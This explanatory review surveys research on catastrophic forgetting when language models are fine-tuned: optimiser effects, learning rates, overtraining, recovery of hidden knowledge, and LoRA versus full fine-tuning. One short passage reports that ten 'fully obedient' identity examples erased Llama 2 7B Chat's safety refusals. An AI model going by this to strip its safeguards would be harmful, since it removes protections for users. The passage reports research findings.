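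These pushes are tiny, because the model gives such words very low probabilities in Korean text. Under plain gradient descent the vectors would barely move. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the gradient's square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. (AdamW, the version Han and colleagues used, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, but turning that off made little difference.) If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are about equal in size, so the weight moves by nearly $\eta$ at every step, however small its gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing direction,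 its positive and negative values cancel in $\hat m$ and the weight moves less.

Typical values of $\sqrt{\hat v}$ in these experiments were around $5\times10^{-8}$ in the output layer and $2\times10^{-5}$ in the body. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, an output weight with a consistent gradient therefore takes $5/(5+1)$, or 83%, of a full step, even though its gradient is 400 times smaller than that of a typical body weight. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer alone cuts this to about 0.05% of a full step. The reduction is smaller for output weights with larger gradients, such as those of common Korean tokens.

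This change removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable settings, with models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the models learned Korean at least as well as before. In an eighth setting, with a 160-million-parameter model, training collapsed at the learning rate that would normally have been chosen. The result for the 410-million-parameter model is less secure than the other six. Running six repeats instead of three lowered its average reduction in forgetting from 43.8% to 32.7%, and learning came out 7% worse instead of 10.9% better. Han and colleagues also tried correcting the vectors after training, but this recovered less than 5% of the loss, so the fix has to be applied during training.

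Freezing output embeddings helps much less when the new data use familiar vocabulary. On Alpaca, a set of English instructions and responses, freezing the whole output layer removed only 2.7% of the forgetting in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.3% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Freezing the feed-forward layers in the body removed 28% and 40%, though the models also learned the new data somewhat less well. Drifting output embeddings are therefore a major cause of forgetting when a model learns a new language, but probably a minor one in ordinary English instruction tuning.

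Han and colleagues suggest estimating the risk before training by measuring the share of tokens in the old text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, that share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. But the Korean runs used a higher learning rate than the others, which weakens this evidence. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 on Korean at the rate they had used for code, its loss on old text rose by 0.137 nats, less than the 0.181-nat rise after training on code. The two figures come from slightly different sets of old text, but they suggest that the learning rate accounts for much of the apparent effect of vocabulary.

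### Why smaller steps forget less

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* fine-tunes four models, each with about a billion parameters, at several learning rates and compares the results at the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the starting model.

According to the paper, this happens because longer steps rotate the features more for the same reduction in loss. Doubling a step's length roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 1°, while a step twice as long lowers it by 0.15 and rotates them by 2°. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes either three short steps, which rotate the features by 3° in total, or two long ones, which rotate them by 4°.

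Models with equal training loss can perform differently on new examples, so this study cannot show whether the gentler models were as good at the new task. Joshi and colleagues did measure new-task performance. When they chose the settings for a chemistry task by its score alone, the model gained 2.2 points more on chemistry but lost 7.1 points more on older abilities than when they chose settings for both learning and retention. They found the same general pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model.

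A low learning rate did not work well for every task. On questions from the US bar exam, the settings that kept the average drop in older abilities within 3 points improved the new score by only 7.3 points. The best settings by the combined measure gained 23.3 points on the exam questions but lost 9.9 on older abilities. A third pass through the data helped slightly but did not fully make up for the low rate. Training for less time at a high rate would not have prevented the damage, because catastrophic forgetting began early in training.

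Marek and colleagues measured how much low learning rates lengthen training. They pre-trained models with 6 million parameters on English, then fine-tuned each at a different rate until it reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but the benefit shrank as the rate fell. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of training steps needed, with almost no further reduction in forgetting. Smaller batches can allow more steps without more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues found that, at rates below the point where severe forgetting began, smaller batches generally matched or improved learning without causing more forgetting.

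Some forgetting remains even at low learning rates. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports results for models of three sizes fine-tuned at a low learning rate on iGSM, a collection of synthetic maths problems. Their scores on the new task rose from 0.14–0.23 to 0.93–0.97, while their general scores fell by 0.078, 0.075 and 0.082.

In one case, the lower learning rate did more damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares two learning rates for teaching Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pre-trained model, to reason through problems. Before this training, the model scored 14.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.2% on a test of instruction following.

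| Training | AIME 2024 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rate, one pass | 44.3% | 54.3% |
| Lower rate, one pass | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| Lower rate, two passes | 39.0% | 41.6% |

The higher rate was five times the lower one. The lower-rate model learned less but lost more, which the step-length argument does not predict. One possible reason is that a model partway through learning a new style of answer does badly on tests that require the old one, then recovers as it finishes learning the new style. If so, a short run at a low rate could end when scores are lowest. Either way, a lower rate does not guarantee retention, so developers still have to measure it.

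### Changing the rate during training

A developer can also vary the learning rate as training goes on. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes lowering it whenever the loss on the new data is high. The argument starts from a bound on how much the old-task loss can rise in one training step:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}} + C_2\,\eta^2 L_{\text{batch}}$$

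$L_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The bound holds for plain gradient descent because a step of a given length can change the old outputs only by a limited amount, and the step's length is at most proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}}$. At a constant learning rate, the bound therefore allows the most change when the loss is high, usually at the start of training.

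The proposed schedule, FINCH, sets the learning rate to a base value divided by the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a fixed maximum. If the average loss is 4, the model trains at half the base rate. If the average falls to 0.25, the rate rises to twice the base rate, or to the maximum if that is lower.

The researchers tested FINCH on a chemistry task, on following instructions in Galician, and on learning facts about invented authors. These results are for the facts task, using Qwen3-4B. The last column is the average change across four tests of commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and instruction following.

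| Method | New-task accuracy | Average change on older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| SFT at a fixed low rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

Across two models and three tasks, the average changes added up to a loss of 61.9 points for ordinary SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. But in these averages, gains on some tests partly offset losses on others. After Llama-3-8B learned the facts task with FINCH, it lost 4.2 points on one commonsense test and gained 2.2 on another.

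The comparison probably also understates how well ordinary SFT can do. The researchers chose each competing method's settings by new-task score alone, and Joshi and colleagues showed that this can select a needlessly damaging run. The results for ordinary SFT include one aggressive and one very gentle setting, but no full trade-off curve between them. A moderate fixed rate might have done nearly as well as FINCH.

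The theory explains less than it seems to, because the experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients so that step length depends only weakly on gradient size. The square-root rule therefore does not follow directly from the proof. FINCH may work simply because it takes small steps early in training, when the model's features change fastest.

Another way to avoid large, damaging updates is to introduce some of the new data during pre-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares ordinary pre-training with pre-training that includes a small share of the specialised data later used for fine-tuning. After 200 billion tokens, the two kinds of model predicted general text about equally well. But the ordinary models began fine-tuning with a higher loss on the specialised data, needed more aggressive training to catch up, and forgot more. Only whoever pre-trains the model can use this method,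 and only if they know in advance what it will have to learn.

### Long pre-training and spare capacity

A model that has had more pre-training is usually better before fine-tuning, but it can be worse afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions, and about 2% worse on some general tests, than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

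To find the cause, the researchers pre-trained much smaller models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. As pre-training increased, performance after adding noise improved at first, then got worse once this growing fragility outweighed the benefit of extra pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

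Their analysis of a simple linear network shows how this can happen. Pre-training learns the strongest features of the data first and weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ reduces the error by $\sigma^2$, but it also makes the model more sensitive to noise in its weights, which adds $c\sigma$ to the error, where $c$ depends on the amount of noise. If $c=0.5$, learning a feature of strength 2 reduces the error by 4 and adds back 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 reduces the error by 0.09 but adds 0.15, so the total error rises.

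A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can offset the extra fragility that comes with longer pre-training, but sometimes the model then does worse on the new task. Each time Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task. Even so, more pre-training eventually raised the loss on general web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks.

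Marek and colleagues attribute the harm from overtraining to a lack of spare capacity. Earlier estimates suggest that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could store at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pre-trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 120 million tokens, and another on 17,000 per parameter, or about 100 billion. They then trained both on Spanish, while penalising changes in their predictions on text the models had generated. The briefly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English.

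When the penalty on changed predictions was weak, every model in the related experiments reached the target loss on Spanish, but with severe forgetting. Spare capacity makes it possible to learn without forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning won't necessarily find that solution, just as it missed $(3,-1)$ in the two-weight model.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* offers a different explanation. It argues that reducing the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, as developers usually do, leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have large effects. SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept a constant rate for most of its pre-training. Its sharpness stayed level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply, and fine-tuning caused much more forgetting in versions of the model saved after that point. If capacity were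 the whole explanation, forgetting should have grown gradually as the model trained on more text.

The falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation either. Springer and colleagues reduced the rate to zero in all their small models, yet those pre-trained for longer were more fragile. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can run short of capacity and also end pre-training in a sharp region of the loss landscape. Marek and colleagues also found evidence that optimisation plays a role. Among models pre-trained to the same English loss, those trained at higher learning rates forgot less when they later learned Spanish.

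How much this affects the models people use is less clear. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter when the harm appeared. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such effect at 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, falls between them at about 1,900. Most of the evidence for a hard capacity limit comes from models with at most 46 million parameters, so the number of tokens at which a larger model reaches that limit is still unknown.

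### Do larger models forget less?

If capacity matters, larger models should forget less, and some experiments support this. Marek and colleagues found that among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less when fine-tuned to the same loss on new data. Replaying old data helped much more than using a larger model. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on some language pairs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost much less of its ability to translate other pairs than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Forgetting also increased with the amount of fine-tuning data.

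Other experiments found no benefit from size. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares models of several sizes trained on science questions. Larger models began with better general abilities, but at every size, reaching high accuracy on the new task required a substantial loss on older tests. The three general-score losses on iGSM were also nearly identical, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation in models of up to 80 billion parameters. Accounts of an earlier study by Luo and colleagues conflict. *RL's Razor* cites it as evidence that forgetting decreases with model size, whereas Harmon and colleagues summarise it as finding that forgetting increases.

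Researchers disagree partly because they hold different things constant. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, forgetting fell from 0.66 nats in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to 0.10 nats in one with 12 billion. But both models trained on the same 40 million tokens, so the larger one saw far less data per parameter, and its learning rate was less than a third as high. In a separate, longer run of the 12-billion-parameter model, forgetting rose from 0.044 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.076 after 160 million. Its low initial figure therefore partly reflects how little it had been trained.

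Comparisons at equal pre-training loss have a different limitation, because a small model needs much more text than a large one to reach the same loss and so ends up closer to its capacity. Developers don't normally stop training a large model once its loss matches a smaller one's, and a large model that has used up its spare capacity could forget just as much. A larger model therefore probably helps when it has more spare capacity for new information, but parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a model will forget.

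## Is the old knowledge erased or only harder to reach?

When a fine-tuned model stops giving an answer it used to give, training may have overwritten the information, or the information may still be in the weights but the usual prompts no longer bring it out. If it is still there, a reworded prompt, a small edit to the weights or brief training on something unrelated should be able to restore the answer. If it was overwritten, the model has to learn the material again, about as slowly as a model that never knew it.

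Restoring a lost fact shows that the model still held it, provided that the repair could not have supplied it. Suppose a model stops naming Canberra as Australia's capital, then names it again after training on European capitals. This is good evidence that the knowledge survived, because the training data never mentioned Australia. Training on the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would not be evidence, because the sentence supplies the answer. Copying weights back from the starting model, or distilling from it, could also supply the answer.

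### Treating a prompt as the wrong task

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed an early version of the hidden-knowledge explanation in 2023. As O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuning makes a model more likely to treat a prompt as an example of the new task. As a formula:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{task})$$

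Suppose a model summarises articles well 90% of the time when it treats the request as a summarising task, and never when it treats the request as a quiz question. If fine-tuning on quiz questions cuts the probability that it treats the request as a summarising task from 95% to 20%, its success rate falls from about 86% to 18%. Its summarising skill, the second factor in the formula, is still 90%.

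On this account, prompts unlike the new data should work better. Kotha and colleagues found that such prompts did bring old behaviour back, and called the technique conjugate prompting. If the new data were all in English, a user could ask the question in French and translate the reply. A translated question doesn't contain the answer, so a correct reply must draw on knowledge that survived fine-tuning.

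Results from automatic prompt searches are harder to interpret. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) used 100 questions per task that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but got wrong afterwards. Adding a meaningless string of characters to the instructions recovered about 90% of the correct answers. But the search looked for a separate string for each question, one that would make the model produce either the correct answer or the beginning of the reasoning, so the string itself may supply part of the answer.

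### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it a question-and-answer format but no new facts. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

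To test whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the tested facts would have scored close to zero. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. They call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

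They saw a similar reversal in Llama 2 7B Chat. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, then training on ten refusals raised it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because the test consisted only of harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also have scored well.

In the experiment with invented people, the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the original question format had. Zheng and colleagues concluded that these steps were undoing that learning and that the lower layers played a crucial part, so they tried freezing those layers and the input embeddings.

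| Training on the new people | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Seven lower layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

None of the other methods tested without stored old data scored above 23% on the old questions while keeping new-task accuracy above 99%. But about 96% of the facts were intact in the recovery test even after ordinary fine-tuning, so even with freezing, the model failed to recall many facts it still held. Freezing can also hinder new learning. In a series of factual edits to Llama 3 8B, freezing one layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

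### Forgetting that reverses without old data

Palit and colleagues saw old facts return without retraining on old data. They pre-trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. Each group's answers, such as home cities and employers, came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group's facts fell to 53%, rose to 93% as training on the new people continued, and then declined to 75%. The new data contained nothing about the first group, so the facts that returned must have stayed in the weights.

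This happens because early training moves the model's internal states for old and new facts alike in a common direction that favours the new answers. Suppose the right answer to an old question, Boston, scores 8, and Denver, a city from the second list, scores 5. If the shift adds 4 to Denver's score, the model answers Denver, although Boston still scores higher than every other city on its own list. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the scores at the lowest point, recall rose from 53% to 99%.

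The shift later shrinks because of the network's normalization layers, which rescale internal states to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less room for the parts that distinguish one person from another. Once the model has learned those parts for the new people, the shift interferes with them, and further training reduces it. Changes specific to each old fact, however, keep accumulating, which explains the final decline.

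Recovery was weaker in OLMo 2 1B, a real pre-trained model. When it learned arbitrary details about invented people, its recall of facts it had already learned fell from 87% to 28%, then rose only to 38% by step 400. When it learned who manufactured real products, recall fell to 55% by step 400 and kept falling. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift stayed useful in the manufacturer task because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer.

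However, many of those facts were still recoverable. The researchers removed the single strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. At step 400 of the product experiment, this raised recall of the old facts from 55% to 79%, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Removing the strongest direction also sharply reduced recall of the new facts, from 100% to 66%.

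### Spectral Unforgetting

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, took nearly the opposite approach and kept the strongest directions. Their method needs no data or further training, only the starting weights and the fine-tuned weights. It treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the change, $\Delta = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{start}}$.
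2. Split the change into simple pieces with a singular value decomposition, $\Delta = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, where $s_i$ is the strength of piece $i$.
3. Set a cut-off based on the median strength. For a square matrix it is about 2.858 times the median.
4. Delete every piece below the cut-off and add the rest back to the starting weights.

If the strengths were 10, 6, 2, 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the median would be 1 and the cut-off about 2.86, so only the first two pieces would remain. The reasoning is that the new task pushes the weights consistently in a few directions, while random differences between batches of examples leave many weak changes that don't help with the new task but can damage old abilities. The cut-off comes from a mathematical result on the best way to separate a simple signal from random noise in a matrix.

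Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested the resulting 14 models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, fine-tuning lowered 30 by at least 3 points and raised 55 by at least 3 points. The repair recovered 80.9% of the losses on average and kept 73.1% of the gains. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its score on a set of school maths problems from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered about 88% of that loss. Interpolating between the old and new weights recovered nearly as much of the losses on average but kept only 55.8% of the gains.

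The repaired models kept 97.3% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the new task. This figure may understate the loss, because it is a share of the total accuracy rather than of the improvement from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, a repaired model would score 77.8%, losing more than a fifth of the improvement.

These results show that much of the damage to the fine-tuned Qwen model can be removed without removing most of the new learning. They don't show that the model still held the knowledge needed to do the maths, because the repair puts back much of the starting model. Deleting every piece of the change would restore all the old abilities, even if fine-tuning had erased them. The same caution applies to *HyperRepair* (2026), which adds small side networks to a fine-tuned model and restores its general scores to 93.4% of the starting model's. A separate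 network, trained on repairs to other models, generates these additions, so they may supply some of the missing ability themselves.

Deleting the strongest direction and deleting the weak ones can both help, and the two edits may repair different kinds of damage. Palit and colleagues were mostly reversing a common shift towards new answers, whereas Abro and Tahir target scattered changes that build up during training. Edits made after training do not always work, as Han and colleagues found when they tried to correct output embeddings.

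### Why failed recovery does not prove erasure

A failed attempt to recover old knowledge shows only that one particular prompt, edit or retraining did not work. In the experiment with OLMo and real products, further training did not bring the old facts back, but an edit restored many of them. Nobody can try every possible repair, so failed attempts cannot prove that the information is gone.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* shows how a prompt test can mislead. After fine-tuning had suppressed some rules of an artificial language, the researchers gave the model text that used those rules and let it continue. The model usually chose a continuation that fitted the text, so it could still interpret the rules. But it almost never used them itself, which might wrongly suggest that it had forgotten them.

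O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten facts in the probabilities a model assigns to text. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, repeating each in two fixed formats. At the end of training, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases across three runs. In those cases, a statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from facts learned later, which suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones. However, part of the remaining gain could reflect familiarity with the style of the statements, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the facts could be recovered.

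The speed of relearning is a more informative test if there is a suitable control. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports on small models that could write stories with a twist until they were fine-tuned not to. These models relearned the skill from fewer examples than a model pre-trained without any twists needed to learn it, so something useful had survived the fine-tuning.

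By the same test, long fine-tuning can erase old knowledge. In the artificial-language experiment, the model at first relearned three of the four levels of suppressed rules faster than an untrained network. After far more fine-tuning, it relearned three of the four more slowly than the untrained network, and linear probes could no longer recover the old information from any layer. The relearning comparison comes from a single run, but a small model trained on English and French behaved similarly. When it was fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. If retrained before about step 100, it recovered French immediately, but after that relearning became much harder.

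The researchers attribute the slower loss to random noise accumulating in the weights. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps before the old behaviour disappeared, but quadrupled the number before the underlying representations disappeared. A lower rate therefore leaves a longer period in which the knowledge is hidden but still recoverable.

Retraining has also failed to reverse some losses. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) studies methods designed to remove chosen information from a model. In its main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the removed data restored performance. After a more selective removal method was used, retraining on other data did not restore performance, and the loss appeared irreversible. This is evidence of deeper damage, but the model in that test was not retrained on any of the removed data, which had reversed the loss in the main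 experiments.

Fine-tuning may also unavoidably erase some old knowledge once a model has used up its spare capacity, the limit that Marek and colleagues studied, and no prompt can recover knowledge that has been erased.

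## Does low-rank adaptation forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method uses the learning rate that works best for the new task. But full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate can often match or beat LoRA, and LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning if it is trained too aggressively or on several tasks in a row.

### Why a low-rank change can affect every output

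LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, and its correction to each matrix depends on only a few directions of the input. For a matrix with inputs of 4,096 numbers and a LoRA rank of 16, the correction is zero for any input at right angles to all 16 rows of $A$. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives another reason to expect less forgetting. In a highly simplified setting, it proves an upper limit on how far reinforcement learning can move a model's outputs, measured by KL divergence, and this limit grows with LoRA's rank. In its experiments on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, higher ranks did move the outputs further.

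Real inputs are rarely at right angles to every row of $A$, however. With rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so for an input $x$ the correction adds

$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\,b$$

to the output. Every input with some component along $a$ therefore shifts in the direction of $b$, and nothing in LoRA limits how long $b$ can grow. The two-weight model that went from $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ is an example. Its weights form a matrix with one row, so any change to them has rank 1, and LoRA could have done exactly the same damage as full fine-tuning.

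The size of a low-rank change matters as well as its rank. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that uses the same attention weights in every layer. Small low-rank changes left the model's internal representations nearly intact, but once the changes were large enough, or had passed through enough layers, the representations moved to a different arrangement.

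### Code and mathematics in Llama 2

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers and on 103 million tokens of maths problems. They tested the new skills on 164 short programming problems and a standard set of school maths problems. To measure retention, they averaged accuracy on three tests of commonsense reasoning and school science. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

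After 16 passes through the programming data, the retained average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. The results after fewer passes show how much each model had learned by then:

| Method | Passes | New programming score | Retained average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 4 | 35.8% | 65.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 4 | 41.7% | 63.2% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 4 | 49.8% | 63.1% |
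| Full fine-tuning | 4 | 47.0% | 51.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 | 49.7% | 44.6% |

At ranks 16 and 64, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning, which could explain why it forgot less. But at rank 256, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning did in eight passes, and its average score for retained knowledge was 18.5 points higher.

The results for maths were different. After two passes, full fine-tuning scored 64.1% on the maths problems, with a retained average of 59.9%. LoRA at rank 256 had the same retained average after four passes but scored 62.5%. After 16 passes, the retained averages were still close, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA.

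Biderman and colleagues also trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. On code, LoRA at rank 256 finished with a higher retained average than full fine-tuning (61.7% against 54.5%) but a lower programming score (22.4% against 26.3%). Full fine-tuning had nearly reached LoRA's final programming score after 4 billion tokens, when its retained average was 59.9%. Comparing the two methods at roughly equal programming scores reduces LoRA's retention advantage from 7.2 points to 1.8. On mathematical text, full fine-tuning learned much more than LoRA (29.3% against 20.2%) and forgot no more.

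The choice of learning rate may help explain why LoRA did so well on the programming questions. In a two-pass test of different rates, the best one for full fine-tuning was five times higher on programming than on maths. Two other rates reached at least 90% of the best programming score, so a lower rate might have preserved more knowledge with only a modest drop in that score. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA once they compared many learning rates, but on Llama 2 7B they confirmed this only with maths data. Full fine-tuning already had a slight advantage on maths, so their result does not show that LoRA's large advantage on programming would disappear.

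### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy, but LoRA forgot less, as measured by how well the models predicted missing words in a sample of the pre-training text.

The researchers then used singular value decompositions to compare the weights before and after training. Besides its strength, or singular value, each piece of a matrix has a direction, or singular vector. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions closely matched those of the starting model. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions matched nothing in the original matrix, and the researchers called these intruder dimensions. A direction $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

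$$\max_i \cos(y_j, u_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $u_i$ are all the directions of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen cut-off, such as 0.5. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a new direction that mixes all the old ones equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each, so it counts as an intruder even though it is made up entirely of old directions.

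Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 across RoBERTa models trained with LoRA at several learning rates, and 0.59 across the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. Aggressive training might cause both the intruders and the forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix without further training. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

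As a control, they weakened original directions of similar strength, which increased forgetting. This comparison is unfair because weakening an original direction damages the starting model, while weakening an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, ran a better test by comparing updates of equal size in different layers. Updates to layers where their theory predicted intruders accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as updates to layers where it did not.

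Their theory says that an intruder appears when

$$\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA) > \bar\theta$$

Here $\gamma$ is LoRA's scaling constant, $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the strength of the correction's strongest direction, and $\bar\theta$ is a threshold that depends only on the original matrix. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an update has a total size of 8 (the square root of the sum of its squared strengths). The update crosses the threshold if it is spread evenly over four directions, with a strength of 4 in each, but not if it is spread evenly over 1,024, with a strength of 0.25 in each. Full fine-tuning spreads its updates widely. When Biderman and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 on raw code, the weight change had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction.

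The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases, but the median measured threshold for each model would have done as well (83%). Stronger support comes from a test in which Xie and Alanwar scaled up finished LoRA corrections and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on Wikipedia text. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling a maths correction with a low threshold raised perplexity from 7.2 to 13.7, and quadrupling it raised perplexity to 15,562. In Qwen2.5 7B, quadrupling an instruction-tuning correction with a higher threshold raised perplexity only from 6.7 to 7.8.

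Intruders help explain why some LoRA models forget more than others, but they cannot explain why fully fine-tuned models often forget more than LoRA models, because full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders. The forgetting in fully fine-tuned models presumably comes from many weaker changes, like the ones that *Spectral Unforgetting* removes.

### When LoRA forgets as much or more

At high learning rates, the RoBERTa models trained with LoRA had many intruders and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Forgetting also depended on the scaling constant $\alpha/r$, where the developer chooses $\alpha$. Models trained with $\alpha=8$ did as well on the new task as models trained with $\alpha=2r$, but forgot more. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found a similar exception when comparing LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. LoRA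 had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, but it forgot the most in one where the selected learning rate was unusually high.

LoRA also did worse when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each correction into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, and each new task added intruders. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar model, with average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%. Since LoRA forgot almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks less well. Both methods reached equal accuracy on the first task in the RoBERTa experiment, so their later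 losses are easier to compare.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning when both learned about the same amount. It trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with each method at the same learning rate and counted the questions the model learned and forgot on four question sets. The model learned 549 questions and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA.

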